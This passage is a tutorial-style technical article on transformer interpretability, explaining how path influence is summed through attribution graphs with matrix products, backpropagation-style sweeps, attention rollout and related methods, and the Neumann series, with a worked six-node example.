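# Summing influence over all paths in a transformer with matrix products and Neumann series

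## Nodes, edges and paths in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Information can take a great many routes through the layers between input and output. Researchers who try to explain this computation often draw it as a graph, with nodes for the parts and arrows for the influence of one part on another. One node's total effect on another is the sum of its effects along every path of arrows that joins them. A network of realistic size has too many paths to list, but matrix algebra gives the sum without listing them if the computation is linear, meaning that each node's value is a weighted sum of the values that feed it.

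### The residual stream

Each token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat everything that follows as a running sum called the residual stream. At any depth, the vector at a token's position equals its embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Both read from the stream through a linear projection and add their results back into it. Since layers only add to the stream, a later layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the sum into logits.

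The heads within a layer work in parallel. Elhage and colleagues point out that stacking the heads' outputs and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, as textbooks describe it, is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results. Each head therefore contributes a separate term to the sum. Within a head, an attention pattern determines how much the head takes from each position, and a linear map determines what it carries over. With the pattern fixed, the head's output is linear in the residual stream.

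This additive structure lets us multiply out the network like brackets in algebra, giving a sum with one term for each end-to-end path. A model with no layers is just the embedding matrix followed by the unembedding matrix. With one layer of 12 heads, leaving out the MLP for now, the product expands into 13 terms. One goes straight down the stream, and the other 12 pass through one head each. A second such layer gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms, of which one skips both layers, 24 pass through a single head, and 144 pass through a head in each layer.

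### How many routes there are

*GPT-2 Small*, an early language model with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP, as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) sets out. In each layer a route can skip attention or pass through one of the 12 heads, which makes 13 options. It can then skip the MLP or pass through it, which makes 2. That is 26 options per layer, and over 12 layers

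26^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^16 routes.

A computer that processed a billion of these routes a second would need about three years to process them all. Doubling the depth squares the number of routes, to about 9 × 10^33. These counts exclude token positions. A route can also move from one position to another each time it passes through an attention head, so longer prompts multiply the count further.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) found 2^n paths in networks with n skippable blocks, before path counting was applied to language models. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) counted the paths through attention layers by length. With L layers of H heads, C(L, l) × H^l paths pass through exactly l heads, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. For 12 layers of 12 heads, these add up to 13^12, about 2.3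 × 10^13, and the choice of going through or skipping each MLP multiplies that by 2^12. More than three quarters of the paths pass through a head in at least 11 of the 12 layers.

Long paths may have little influence. Dong and colleagues proved that attention without skips or MLPs drives all tokens toward the same vector extremely fast as depth grows, and they inferred that networks with skips rely heavily on short paths. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) also notes that a few relatively shallow paths often account for most of the effect in residual networks. Keeping only the attention paths that use three heads or fewer would still leave about 390,000, even with MLPs and token positions left out, and terms that are negligible individually may matter together. In a small two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that the two-head terms mattered little even as a group,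 but they warned that larger models might differ.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* describes how to unfold a network into a tree by copying every shared part until each path has its own copy of the input. This works well for testing a chosen path, but fully unfolding the 12-layer network above would require 9.5 × 10^16 copies of the input, one for each path.

### Features, transcoders and errors

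So far we have treated the MLP as a single node. But an MLP is not linear, so its response to a sum of inputs differs from the sum of its responses to each input. We therefore can't multiply it out as we can an attention head with a fixed attention pattern. Its individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because a typical neuron fires for several unrelated concepts.

Later work therefore changed the units. A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal activations that is active on few inputs and, ideally, stands for one concept. To find features in an MLP, researchers train a transcoder, a wide and sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from its input. In the notation of Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the transcoder takes the MLP's input h and computes

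z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), then h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and h̃′ is the prediction. The function f is often a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used on the Qwen-3 family have 163,840 features each, most of which are zero on any given input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more likely.

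Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) adopted this design in *Circuit Tracing* because it makes the resulting graphs much simpler, since one feature can replace a series of near-duplicates in successive layers.

This helps with path sums because the nonlinearity is now confined to the feature's threshold. While a ReLU feature is on, its activation equals its input.

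Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the resulting model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of a set of test prompts. They therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. It uses transcoders in place of MLPs and adds back the transcoders' errors on that prompt as constants. It also freezes the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, which would otherwise make the links between features nonlinear. The local replacement model reproduces the original model's outputs exactly on that prompt, but its constants would be wrong for any other.

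### The attribution graph

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model's computation on its prompt. It has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. An error node represents what a transcoder failed to reconstruct. The graph need not include every possible output token. The software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes the ten most likely, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

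An edge is an arrow from a source node s to a target node t, and it stands for the direct effect of s on t, the contribution that passes through no other node. Ameisen and colleagues compute it as

direct effect = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a weight: the amount by which the target's input rises when the source's activation rises by one. (Embedding and error nodes have no activation in this sense, so one can set theirs to 1 and let the weight carry the whole contribution.) Edges leave embeddings, features and errors, and they end at features and logits. No edge enters an error node, since the errors are constants and nothing earlier in the graph accounts for them. Leaving aside any bias, a feature's input is the sum of the direct effects that arrive at it.

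The graph has no cycles because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, and from a token position to itself or to positions further right.

A path in an attribution graph is a sequence of features, with attention heads included in the edges rather than as nodes. Each edge weight w(s→t) already sums every route from s to t that goes through heads and skip connections without meeting another feature. This removes many of the routes counted earlier, but the number of paths through features is still enormous. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, and up to millions of edges even for short prompts. Suppose about a hundred features at a single position are spread evenly over 17 layers, six to a layer, and each has an edge to every feature in later layers. A path from the embedding to a logit then has seven options per layer, one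 of the six features or none, which gives 7^17, or more than 2 × 10^14, paths. Such a graph is too large to read whole, so researchers prune it first.

### A six-node example

The following graph has the same parts and is small enough to check by hand. Let e be an embedding and r an error node, each with activation 1. Let f1, f2 and f3 be ReLU features without biases, and let y be the logit of one output token. Seven edges join these six nodes.

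| Source | Target | Weight | Activation of source | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | f1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| e | f2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| r | f2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f1 | f3 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| f2 | f3 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| f2 | y | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| f3 | y | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The input to each feature is the sum of the direct effects on it, which is 4 for f1, 3 + 1 = 4 for f2, and 6 − 4 = 2 for f3. All three inputs are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and these are also the activations. The logit y is likewise the sum of the direct effects on it, 3 + 2 = 5.

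A path is a sequence of directed edges leading from one node to another, and its strength is the product of the edge values along it, here the weights. Three paths lead from e to y:

- e → f1 → f3 → y, with strength 4 × 1.5 × 1 = 6
- e → f2 → f3 → y, with strength 3 × (−1) × 1 = −3
- e → f2 → y, with strength 3 × 0.75 = 2.25

They add up to 5.25. From r there are two:

- r → f2 → f3 → y, with strength 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1
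- r → f2 → y, with strength 1 × 0.75 = 0.75

These add up to −0.25. The total effect of one node on another is the sum of its contributions along every path between them, where each contribution is the source's activation times the path's strength. With activations of 1, e and r have total effects on y of 5.25 and −0.25, which sum to the logit, 5. The products must use weights rather than direct effects. Multiplying the direct effects along the first path would include the activations of f1 and f3 as extra factors, giving 4 × 6 × 2 = 48, which has no meaning here.

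A feature's direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Feature f2 has a direct effect of 3 on the logit y, but it also reduces f3, and the path through f3 contributes 4 × (−1) × 1 = −4. The total effect of f2 is therefore 3 − 4 = −1, and setting f2 to zero raises the logit from 5 to 6.

Direct and total influence also differ in real models. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. They found features for the upcoming noun, then set their activations to zero where the model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. The probability of the correct article changed as expected, mainly in the "an" cases. When they repeated the changes with all other features frozen, leaving only direct effects, the results were much weaker, and boosting the features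 hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence evidently ran through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

The rule of multiplying along paths and adding across them comes from statistics. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) cites Wright (1934) for it. Wright worked with linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its immediate causes plus an error term. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, gives the modern definitions, in which the direct effect is the edge's coefficient alone, the change in the target per unit change in the source. Attribution graphs also multiply this coefficient by the source's activation.

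To hand the example to matrix algebra, put the weights into a table W with one row and one column per node. The order of the indices is a convention, and authors differ. Here the target comes first, so W[f3, f1] = 1.5 is the weight of the edge from f1 to f3. Shimokawa and the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues use the same order. A row then lists what a node receives and a column lists what it sends:

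| Target \ source | e | r | f1 | f2 | f3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

The rows for e and r are all zeros because those nodes have no incoming edges. With the nodes sorted so that sources come before their targets, every nonzero entry falls below the diagonal. Any graph without cycles can be sorted this way.

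## Summing paths layer by layer with matrix products

Matrix multiplication sums over paths by definition. Suppose a graph has its nodes in layers and every edge leads from one layer to the next. Let the matrix B hold the edge weights from the first layer to the second, and C those from the second to the third, both with the target's index first, as in W. For a source s in the first layer and a target t in the third, the product has the entry

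(CB)[t, s] = Σ_m C[t, m] × B[m, s],

where m runs over the nodes of the middle layer. Each term is the strength of one path, s → m → t. A missing edge has weight zero, so its terms drop out. With targets first, the matrix of the later layer stands on the left.

A third matrix D, leading to a fourth layer, adds another sum. The strengths of all paths from s to a node u in the fourth layer add up to

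Σ_t Σ_m D[u, t] × C[t, m] × B[m, s] = Σ_t D[u, t] × (Σ_m C[t, m] × B[m, s]).

The left side lists every path. By the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), it equals the right side, which is what matrix multiplication computes. The bracket sums over all paths from s to t, and we need to compute it only once for each t, however many paths continue from there.

In the six-node example, two of the three paths from e to y start with the edge e → f2, so we can take its weight of 3 outside a bracket:

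4 × 1.5 × 1 + 3 × (−1) × 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 6 + 3 × (−1 + 0.75) = 6 + 3 × (−0.25) = 5.25.

The −0.25 is the total effect of one unit of f2 on y over both paths. The error node r reaches y only through f2, so its sum is 1 × (−0.25) = −0.25.

The saving is slight in a graph with five paths, but it grows exponentially with depth. If ten layers of 100 nodes lie between one source and one target, and every node connects to all nodes in the next layer, there are 100^10 = 10^20 paths. To sum over them, we multiply the row of 100 weights into the target by nine 100 × 100 matrices and then by the column of weights out of the source, which takes 90,100 multiplications.

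### Skip connections and the identity

The edge f2 → y breaks the layered pattern because it skips f3. A transformer's residual stream likewise carries values past every layer. Adding the identity to each layer's matrix accounts for these skips by letting every node keep its value when the layer is applied.

Split W into three 6 × 6 matrices. W_1 holds the edges into f1 and f2, W_2 those into f3, and W_3 those into y. Then multiply:

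(I + W_3)(I + W_2)(I + W_1).

Expanding the product gives eight terms, one for each way of choosing either the identity or the edges in each of the three layers. Only two of them connect e to y. The term W_3 W_2 W_1 contains the two paths through f3, with strengths 6 and −3. In W_3 W_1, the second layer contributes the identity, which carries f2 through unchanged, and the path then goes directly from f2 to y, with strength 2.25. The entry for target y and source e is therefore 6 − 3 + 2.25 = 5.25. The entry for r is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Both match the sums computed by hand. No path appears twice, because each node receives its edges in only one layer.

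This is how we got the 13 terms earlier for a one-layer model with 12 heads, one for each head and one for the identity. The next section drops the division into layers and uses powers of the single matrix W instead.

### The backward sweep

The full product gives the effect of every node on every other. Often we want only the effects on one output, which is a single row of it. To get that row, start with a row vector that has 1 for y and 0 elsewhere, and multiply it by one layer matrix at a time, beginning with the last layer:

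| | e | r | f1 | f2 | f3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After I + W_3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| After I + W_2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| After I + W_1 | 5.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |

At the second step, the path through f3 adds −1 to the 0.75 from f2's direct edge. The last row gives the change in y per unit of each node, summed over all paths. Multiplying each entry by its node's activation gives that node's total effect. For f2 this is 4 × (−0.25) = −1, as found earlier. A forward sweep does the same with a column vector and gives the effect of one source on every target.

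Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a neural network trains, does this same sweep. The derivative of the output with respect to a node is the sum, over all directed paths from the node to the output, of the product of the local derivatives along each path. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) credit this formula to Bauer (1974) in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*. To compute this sum, backpropagation gives the output the value 1 and every other node the value 0, then visits the nodes from last to first. At each node v, it multiplies v's value by the derivative of v with respect to each node u that feeds v, and adds the result to u's value. Each edge takes one multiplication and one addition, so the running time grows with the number of edges, not the number of paths.

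In the example, the three ReLUs are on, so each has slope 1 and the local derivatives are the entries of W. Backpropagation therefore returns the last row of the table. In an ordinary nonlinear network, the gradient is still an exact sum over paths, but the edge values are slopes at the current input, so they predict only the effect of small changes.

The sweep works because multiplication distributes over addition, and other pairs of operations have the same property. Du and colleagues replace the sum with a maximum, so the sweep finds the path with the largest product. In the example, that path is e → f1 → f3 → y, with strength 6. Earlier researchers ranked such paths by listing them all, 40,000 for an older kind of network with two layers, and had to approximate when they moved on to the language model BERT.

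The sweep can miss the strongest path when some weights are negative, because a × max(b, c) = max(ab, ac) fails when a is negative. Suppose the edge e → f2 had weight −3. At f2 the sweep would keep 0.75, the larger of 0.75 and −1, and score the best route from e through f2 as −2.25. It would miss the route through f3, whose strength is (−3) × (−1) × 1 = 3. Du and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by taking the absolute values of the weights first, but the search then returns the path with the largest absolute strength, whether positive or negative.

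They tried the maximum version on a six-layer BERT choosing between singular and plural verbs in 670 sentences. For the subject noun, the strongest path ran mostly along skip connections until the last layer, where it went through attention. There, 76% of the gradient passed through the keys, the vectors compared with a query to compute attention weights. A path sum with frozen attention patterns excludes paths through the keys.

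### When each edge is a matrix

So far every edge has carried one number. In the residual stream, each node is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and each edge is a matrix that maps one vector to another. The derivation still holds because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, but we have to keep the factors in order.

Ameisen and colleagues use this to compute the edges of an attribution graph. They take the Jacobian of the residual stream, meaning the matrix of derivatives of its later values with respect to its earlier ones, and block every derivative that would pass through an MLP, an attention pattern or a normalization denominator. What remains is linear. At each layer a path can stay in the stream, which multiplies it by the identity, or go through head h from position i to position j, which multiplies it by a(h, i→j) × OV_h. Here a(h, i→j) is the frozen attention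 weight, and OV_h is the head's fixed map from what it reads to what it writes. Ameisen and colleagues define the frozen Jacobian J as the sum of these products over all paths. By the distributive law, it is also a product with one factor per layer, and the block of each factor that leads from position i to position j is

I (if i = j) + Σ_h a(h, i→j) × OV_h.

The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is then

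w(s→t) = Σ_l enc_t × J_l × dec_s,l,

where dec_s,l is the vector that s writes at layer l, J_l carries it from there to the layer where t reads, and enc_t is the row vector with which t reads. The sum covers every layer that a cross-layer feature writes to before t reads.

One such edge can represent trillions of routes. In a model shaped like GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads per layer, 11 attention layers lie between a feature in the first layer and one in the last. If both features are at the same token position, each layer offers 13 options (one of its 12 heads or the residual connection), which gives 13^11, or about 1.8 × 10^12, routes. If the later feature is one position further right, exactly one of the 11 layers has to move the information, through one of its 12 heads, and the other ten keep their 13 options. That gives 11 × 12 × 13^10, or about 1.8 × 10^13, routes.

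Summing these does not require forming J. For each target feature, Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass through the model with the nonlinear parts blocked. This is the same sweep, started from enc_t instead of a single 1. At each earlier layer, the dot product of the current vector with the vector a source feature writes there gives that layer's share of the edge weight. One pass therefore gives all the edges that end at t.

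### Attention rollout and attention flow

An older method reduces each of these matrices to a single number, the attention weight. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wanted to measure how much each input token matters to a position in a late layer. Raw attention weights don't measure this, because when a head in the fifth layer attends to a position, the vector there is already a mixture of many tokens.

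Their graph has a node for each token position at each layer. They average the attention patterns of all heads in layer l into one matrix P_l, with a row for each position that attends. To represent the skip connection they add the identity, then halve the result so that the rows still sum to 1:

R_l = 0.5 × P_l + 0.5 × I.

Attention rollout is the product R_L × ... × R_2 × R_1. It treats each edge's weight as the proportion of information that passes along that edge, and the product sums over all paths as before.

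In an example with two tokens and two layers, the first token attends only to itself, and the second attends to the first with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, in both layers. Averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the second token's weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Information from the first token can reach the second token's position in the upper layer (0.3 × 1) or in the lower one (0.7 × 0.3), so the first token's rollout score at that position is the sum, 0.51. The second token's own score there is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

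Abnar and Zuidema also proposed an alternative to rollout, attention flow, which treats the same weights as edge capacities in a network. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position. A single path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge. Several paths may share an edge, and their combined flow could exceed its capacity, so attention flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm instead of a matrix product. In the two-token example, the first token gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.7, which reverses the order that rollout gave. The scores need not sum to 1, because the algorithm runs separately for each token.

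Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, for d layers and n tokens, rollout takes on the order of d × n² operations and flow takes on the order of d² × n⁴. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, that is about 3 million operations for rollout and 10 trillion for flow.

They tested both on a small transformer with six layers and eight heads, trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences they compared the scores with two other measures of a token's importance. One was the gradient. The other, blank-out, replaces a token with an "unknown" symbol and records how much the probability of the right answer changes. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 no relation:

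| Compared with | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Blank-out, layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, layer 3 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gradient, layer 6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Both methods outperformed raw attention in the upper layers, and Abnar and Zuidema judged flow the more reliable of the two. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single token, had correlations of 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with the gradient, almost the same as rollout through all six layers. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model that they ran on 100 film-review sentences, the final-layer correlations with the gradient were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They cautioned that the methods rest on many simplifying assumptions, and that both scores would be biased toward the start of the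 text in models where a token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most current language models.

### One number per edge or a whole vector

Several objections to rollout concern what the attention weight omits. A head multiplies its attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector has almost no effect. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of the weighted vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that attention is only one part of each layer and that the rest can greatly change how tokens mix. Rollout has no term for the MLPs and cannot represent inhibition. Attention weights are never negative, so no path can lower the score, and no choice of weights could produce a negative value such as the −0.25 of the error node r.

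Multiplying edge strengths also ignores whether a head reads what an earlier head wrote. Suppose one head writes only to the first coordinate of the stream and a head in the next layer reads only from the second coordinate. If both have an attention weight of 0.9, the path through them gets a strength of 0.81 before the attention matrices are mixed with the identity, but nothing passes along it because the product of the two OV maps is zero. Better edge numbers can't fix this, because each is computed from a single layer and what passes along the path depends on both.

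*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) improves the entries of rollout's layer matrices with a method called ALTI. ALTI writes the output of an attention block at position i as a sum of vectors, one from each position j, plus bias terms. The vector from i itself includes the skip connection, so the balance between attention and skip connection depends on the data instead of being fixed at half and half. A vector scores higher the closer it is to the whole output, with distance measured as the sum of absolute differences between their coordinates. This takes direction into account and keeps a few unusually large coordinates from dominating. ALTI then rescales each position's scores to sum to 1 and multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does.

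Ferrando and colleagues compared methods by deleting each one's highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. On BERT with short film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.074 for rollout, 0.204 for gradient size and 0.317 for ALTI. On subject-verb agreement, the kind of task where rollout had looked good in 2020, the drops were 0.108, 0.284 and 0.372. Rollout's early success on a small model evidently didn't carry over to a standard one, and the edge values were much of the reason.

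*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the vector at every position into one component per input token and sends all the components through the network side by side, instead of using the scalar product. Attention acts linearly on each component when the attention weights are held fixed, and so does layer normalization when its denominator is held at its actual value. For the MLP's activation function f, the method multiplies each coordinate of every component by f(x)/x, where x is that coordinate's value in the full vector, so the components still add up to the true output. (For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.) The method divides each bias among the components according to how strongly each aligns with it, and then passes the components through the final classifier. Each token ends up with a positive or negative contribution to each output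 score, and the contributions sum to that score.

Ignoring biases, a token's component is the sum over all paths of its embedding multiplied by each path's matrix product. DecompX is therefore a forward sweep with matrix-valued edges. For a single output score, one backward sweep through the same fixed maps would give the same contributions.

On the film-review sentences, masking the tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered a fine-tuned BERT's probability for the predicted class by 0.627 on average. The drop was 0.416 with ALTI's ranking and 0.340 with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a neutral input to the real one. DecompX also produced a larger drop than ALTI on three other datasets. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%.

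Not all of this gain comes from using vectors, because DecompX also includes the classifier in the analysis and ALTI doesn't. Removing the classifier hurt DecompX more than removing the MLPs or the biases did. A fairer comparison is with GlobEnc, an earlier method that feeds vector lengths into rollout. DecompX still did better than GlobEnc when Modarressi and colleagues removed the classifier, the MLPs and the biases from its analysis, which is good evidence that collapsing vectors to numbers between layers loses information. They tested only English text classification, on BERT and the similar model RoBERTa.

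### Recent tests of rollout

Rollout is still widely used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. The other is relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through both attention and MLPs and preserves the total at each layer. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses rollout as a baseline for models that generate text about images. Rollout takes little compute there because it needs no gradients, but the paper notes that it can't capture how attention directly influences the prediction.

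*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that rollout looked much the same for different sentences and put most of its weight on a few unimportant tokens in six language models, including versions of Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

For models that attend only backward, the two-token example shows part of the reason. The first token attends only to itself, so weight that arrives there never leaves. The second token keeps 0.7 of its weight per layer, which leaves 0.49 after two layers but only about 0.01 after twelve. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain bounds on the network's weights, any fixed mix of attention and identity, including half and half, drives all the weight to the first token as depth grows. Later tokens keep a share only if the attention's part of the mix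 shrinks fast enough from layer to layer for its sum over all layers to stay finite.

They therefore measured the mix. If X is the stream before the attention layer, Z the attention output and X + Z the stream after it, they set the attention's share to

(‖X + Z‖ + ‖Z‖ − ‖X‖) / (2 × ‖X + Z‖),

where the bars denote the size of a matrix. The share is 0 when attention adds nothing. On ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they compared three versions of rollout with the average influence of each token position, as measured by gradients. The distance between two profiles is how far weight would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, it was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the half-and-half mix and 0.09 with the measured mix. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six of the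 models, their version correctly predicted whether influence would shift toward or away from early and recent tokens in all 24 comparisons.

So the standard mix was hardly better than ignoring skip connections, at least for this purpose. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared averages over many texts, and for some of the models they deliberately removed the effect of content on attention. Their result concerns how influence depends on position, and it doesn't show whether a measured mix would also identify the important words in a particular prompt.

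Two other tests looked at individual inputs, with mixed results. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa to recognize biased news sentences, then checked whether rollout picked out the words that experts had marked as biased. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rollout scored between 0.43 and 0.52, while attention weights multiplied by their gradients scored between 0.54 and 0.69. Agreement with experts shows whether an explanation is plausible to people, but a model may well rely on other words. The printed formula also multiplies the layers in the opposite order from Abnar and Zuidema's. If the code did the same, it followed the paths through the layers in the wrong order.

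Rollout did better on images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They then erased image regions in the order each method ranked them and tracked the model's confidence, so a lower score means the method found the regions that mattered. When they filled the erased regions with zeros, rollout on the transformer scored 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for three other networks paired with a gradient-based method. When they blurred the regions instead, the ranking reversed. RISE, which tests many randomly masked copies of the image without using the network's internals, scored about 0.1 on all four networks. This suggests that the gap came from the explanation methods rather than the networks, and it also means that rollout was not the best method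 available.

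## The Neumann series and matrix inversion

To use a product of layer matrices, we have to sort the nodes into layers and build a matrix for each layer. This is awkward in a feature graph because edges can skip layers. A cross-layer feature in the first layer can have edges to features in every later layer and to the logits. It is simpler to put all the edges into one matrix over all the nodes, like W in the six-node example, and add up the powers of that matrix.

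### Powers and path length

The rule for multiplying two layer matrices also works when both are the same matrix, so W² holds the summed strengths of all paths with exactly two edges. Multiplying by W again adds one edge to the end of each path, so W³ holds the sums for paths with three edges. In general, W^k holds the sums for paths of length k, where length is the number of edges.

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to find which features to edit when a model has to learn a changed fact. It derives the same matrix powers from the chain rule of calculus, which also underlies backpropagation.

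For the example, the row of y in each power is:

| | e | r | f1 | f2 | f3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| W² | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| W³ | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The 2.25 under e is the strength of the path e → f2 → y. The 3 below it is the sum of the strengths of the two longer paths, 6 and −3. No path has four edges, so W⁴ is zero, and the total from e to y is 2.25 + 3 = 5.25. The backward sweep produced the same bottom row, but built it up layer by layer instead of by path length.

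### From the series to an inverse

The sum I + M + M² + ... is called a Neumann series, after the mathematician Carl Neumann. It is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + x + x² + ... = 1/(1 − x), which holds for numbers x between −1 and 1. To see why, stop the series at M^n and multiply by I − M:

(I − M)(I + M + ... + M^n) = (I + M + ... + M^n) − (M + M² + ... + M^(n+1)) = I − M^(n+1).

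Every power between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If M^(n+1) shrinks to zero as n grows, the right side becomes I, and the full series is the inverse of I − M. As Wyss-Gallifent (2023), in *Leontief Input-Output Models*, points out, the series equals the inverse only if the powers go to zero. They do so exactly when every eigenvalue of M has an absolute value below 1. (An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, and the largest absolute value among them is the spectral radius.)

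The I at the start of the series stands for paths of length zero, from each node to itself. Subtracting it gives (I − M)^-1 − I, the sum over all paths with at least one edge.

We can get the same inverse without mentioning paths. In the example, each node's value is a weighted sum of the values that feed it, plus whatever comes from outside the graph. If x is the column of node values and b the column of outside inputs, then

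x = Wx + b, so (I − W)x = b, so x = (I − W)^-1 b.

Here b is 1 for e and r and 0 for the rest, so the product is the sum of the first two columns of the inverse, (1, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5). These are the activations and the logit that we found by hand.

We can compute a single row of the inverse without computing the rest. The row v for y satisfies v(I − W) = u, where u is 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. Solving this from the last node to the first is the same as the backward sweep, and it usually takes much less computation than a full inversion.

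### Graphs without cycles

In an attribution graph, the powers of M eventually equal exactly zero. Sources are sorted before targets, as in W, so each edge moves a path at least one place down the list. In a graph with n nodes, a path therefore has at most n − 1 edges, so M^n = 0. A matrix with a power equal to zero is called nilpotent.

The series usually ends much sooner than that, because it stops at the length of the longest path. W has six rows, but its fourth power is zero. The 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has transcoder features in 17 layers. Its longest possible path starts at an embedding, passes through one feature in each of these layers and ends at a logit, which makes 18 edges. The 19th power is therefore zero, however many nodes the graph has.

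The size of the weights makes no difference. If we multiplied every weight in W by 1,000, W⁴ would still be zero and the inverse would still give the sum of all paths. The inverse always exists because I − M has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1. This is consistent with the eigenvalue condition, since the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, and those of M are all zero.

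Liu and colleagues' algorithm relies on this. It starts with K = M and repeatedly replaces K with MK + M. Each pass adds paths that are one edge longer. For W, the first pass gives W + W² and the second gives W + W² + W³, which is the complete sum.

### Graphs with cycles

People used the Neumann series long before applying it to transformers, often on graphs with cycles. A path can go around a cycle any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths and the powers of the matrix never become zero. The sum is finite only if the contributions of longer paths shrink quickly enough.

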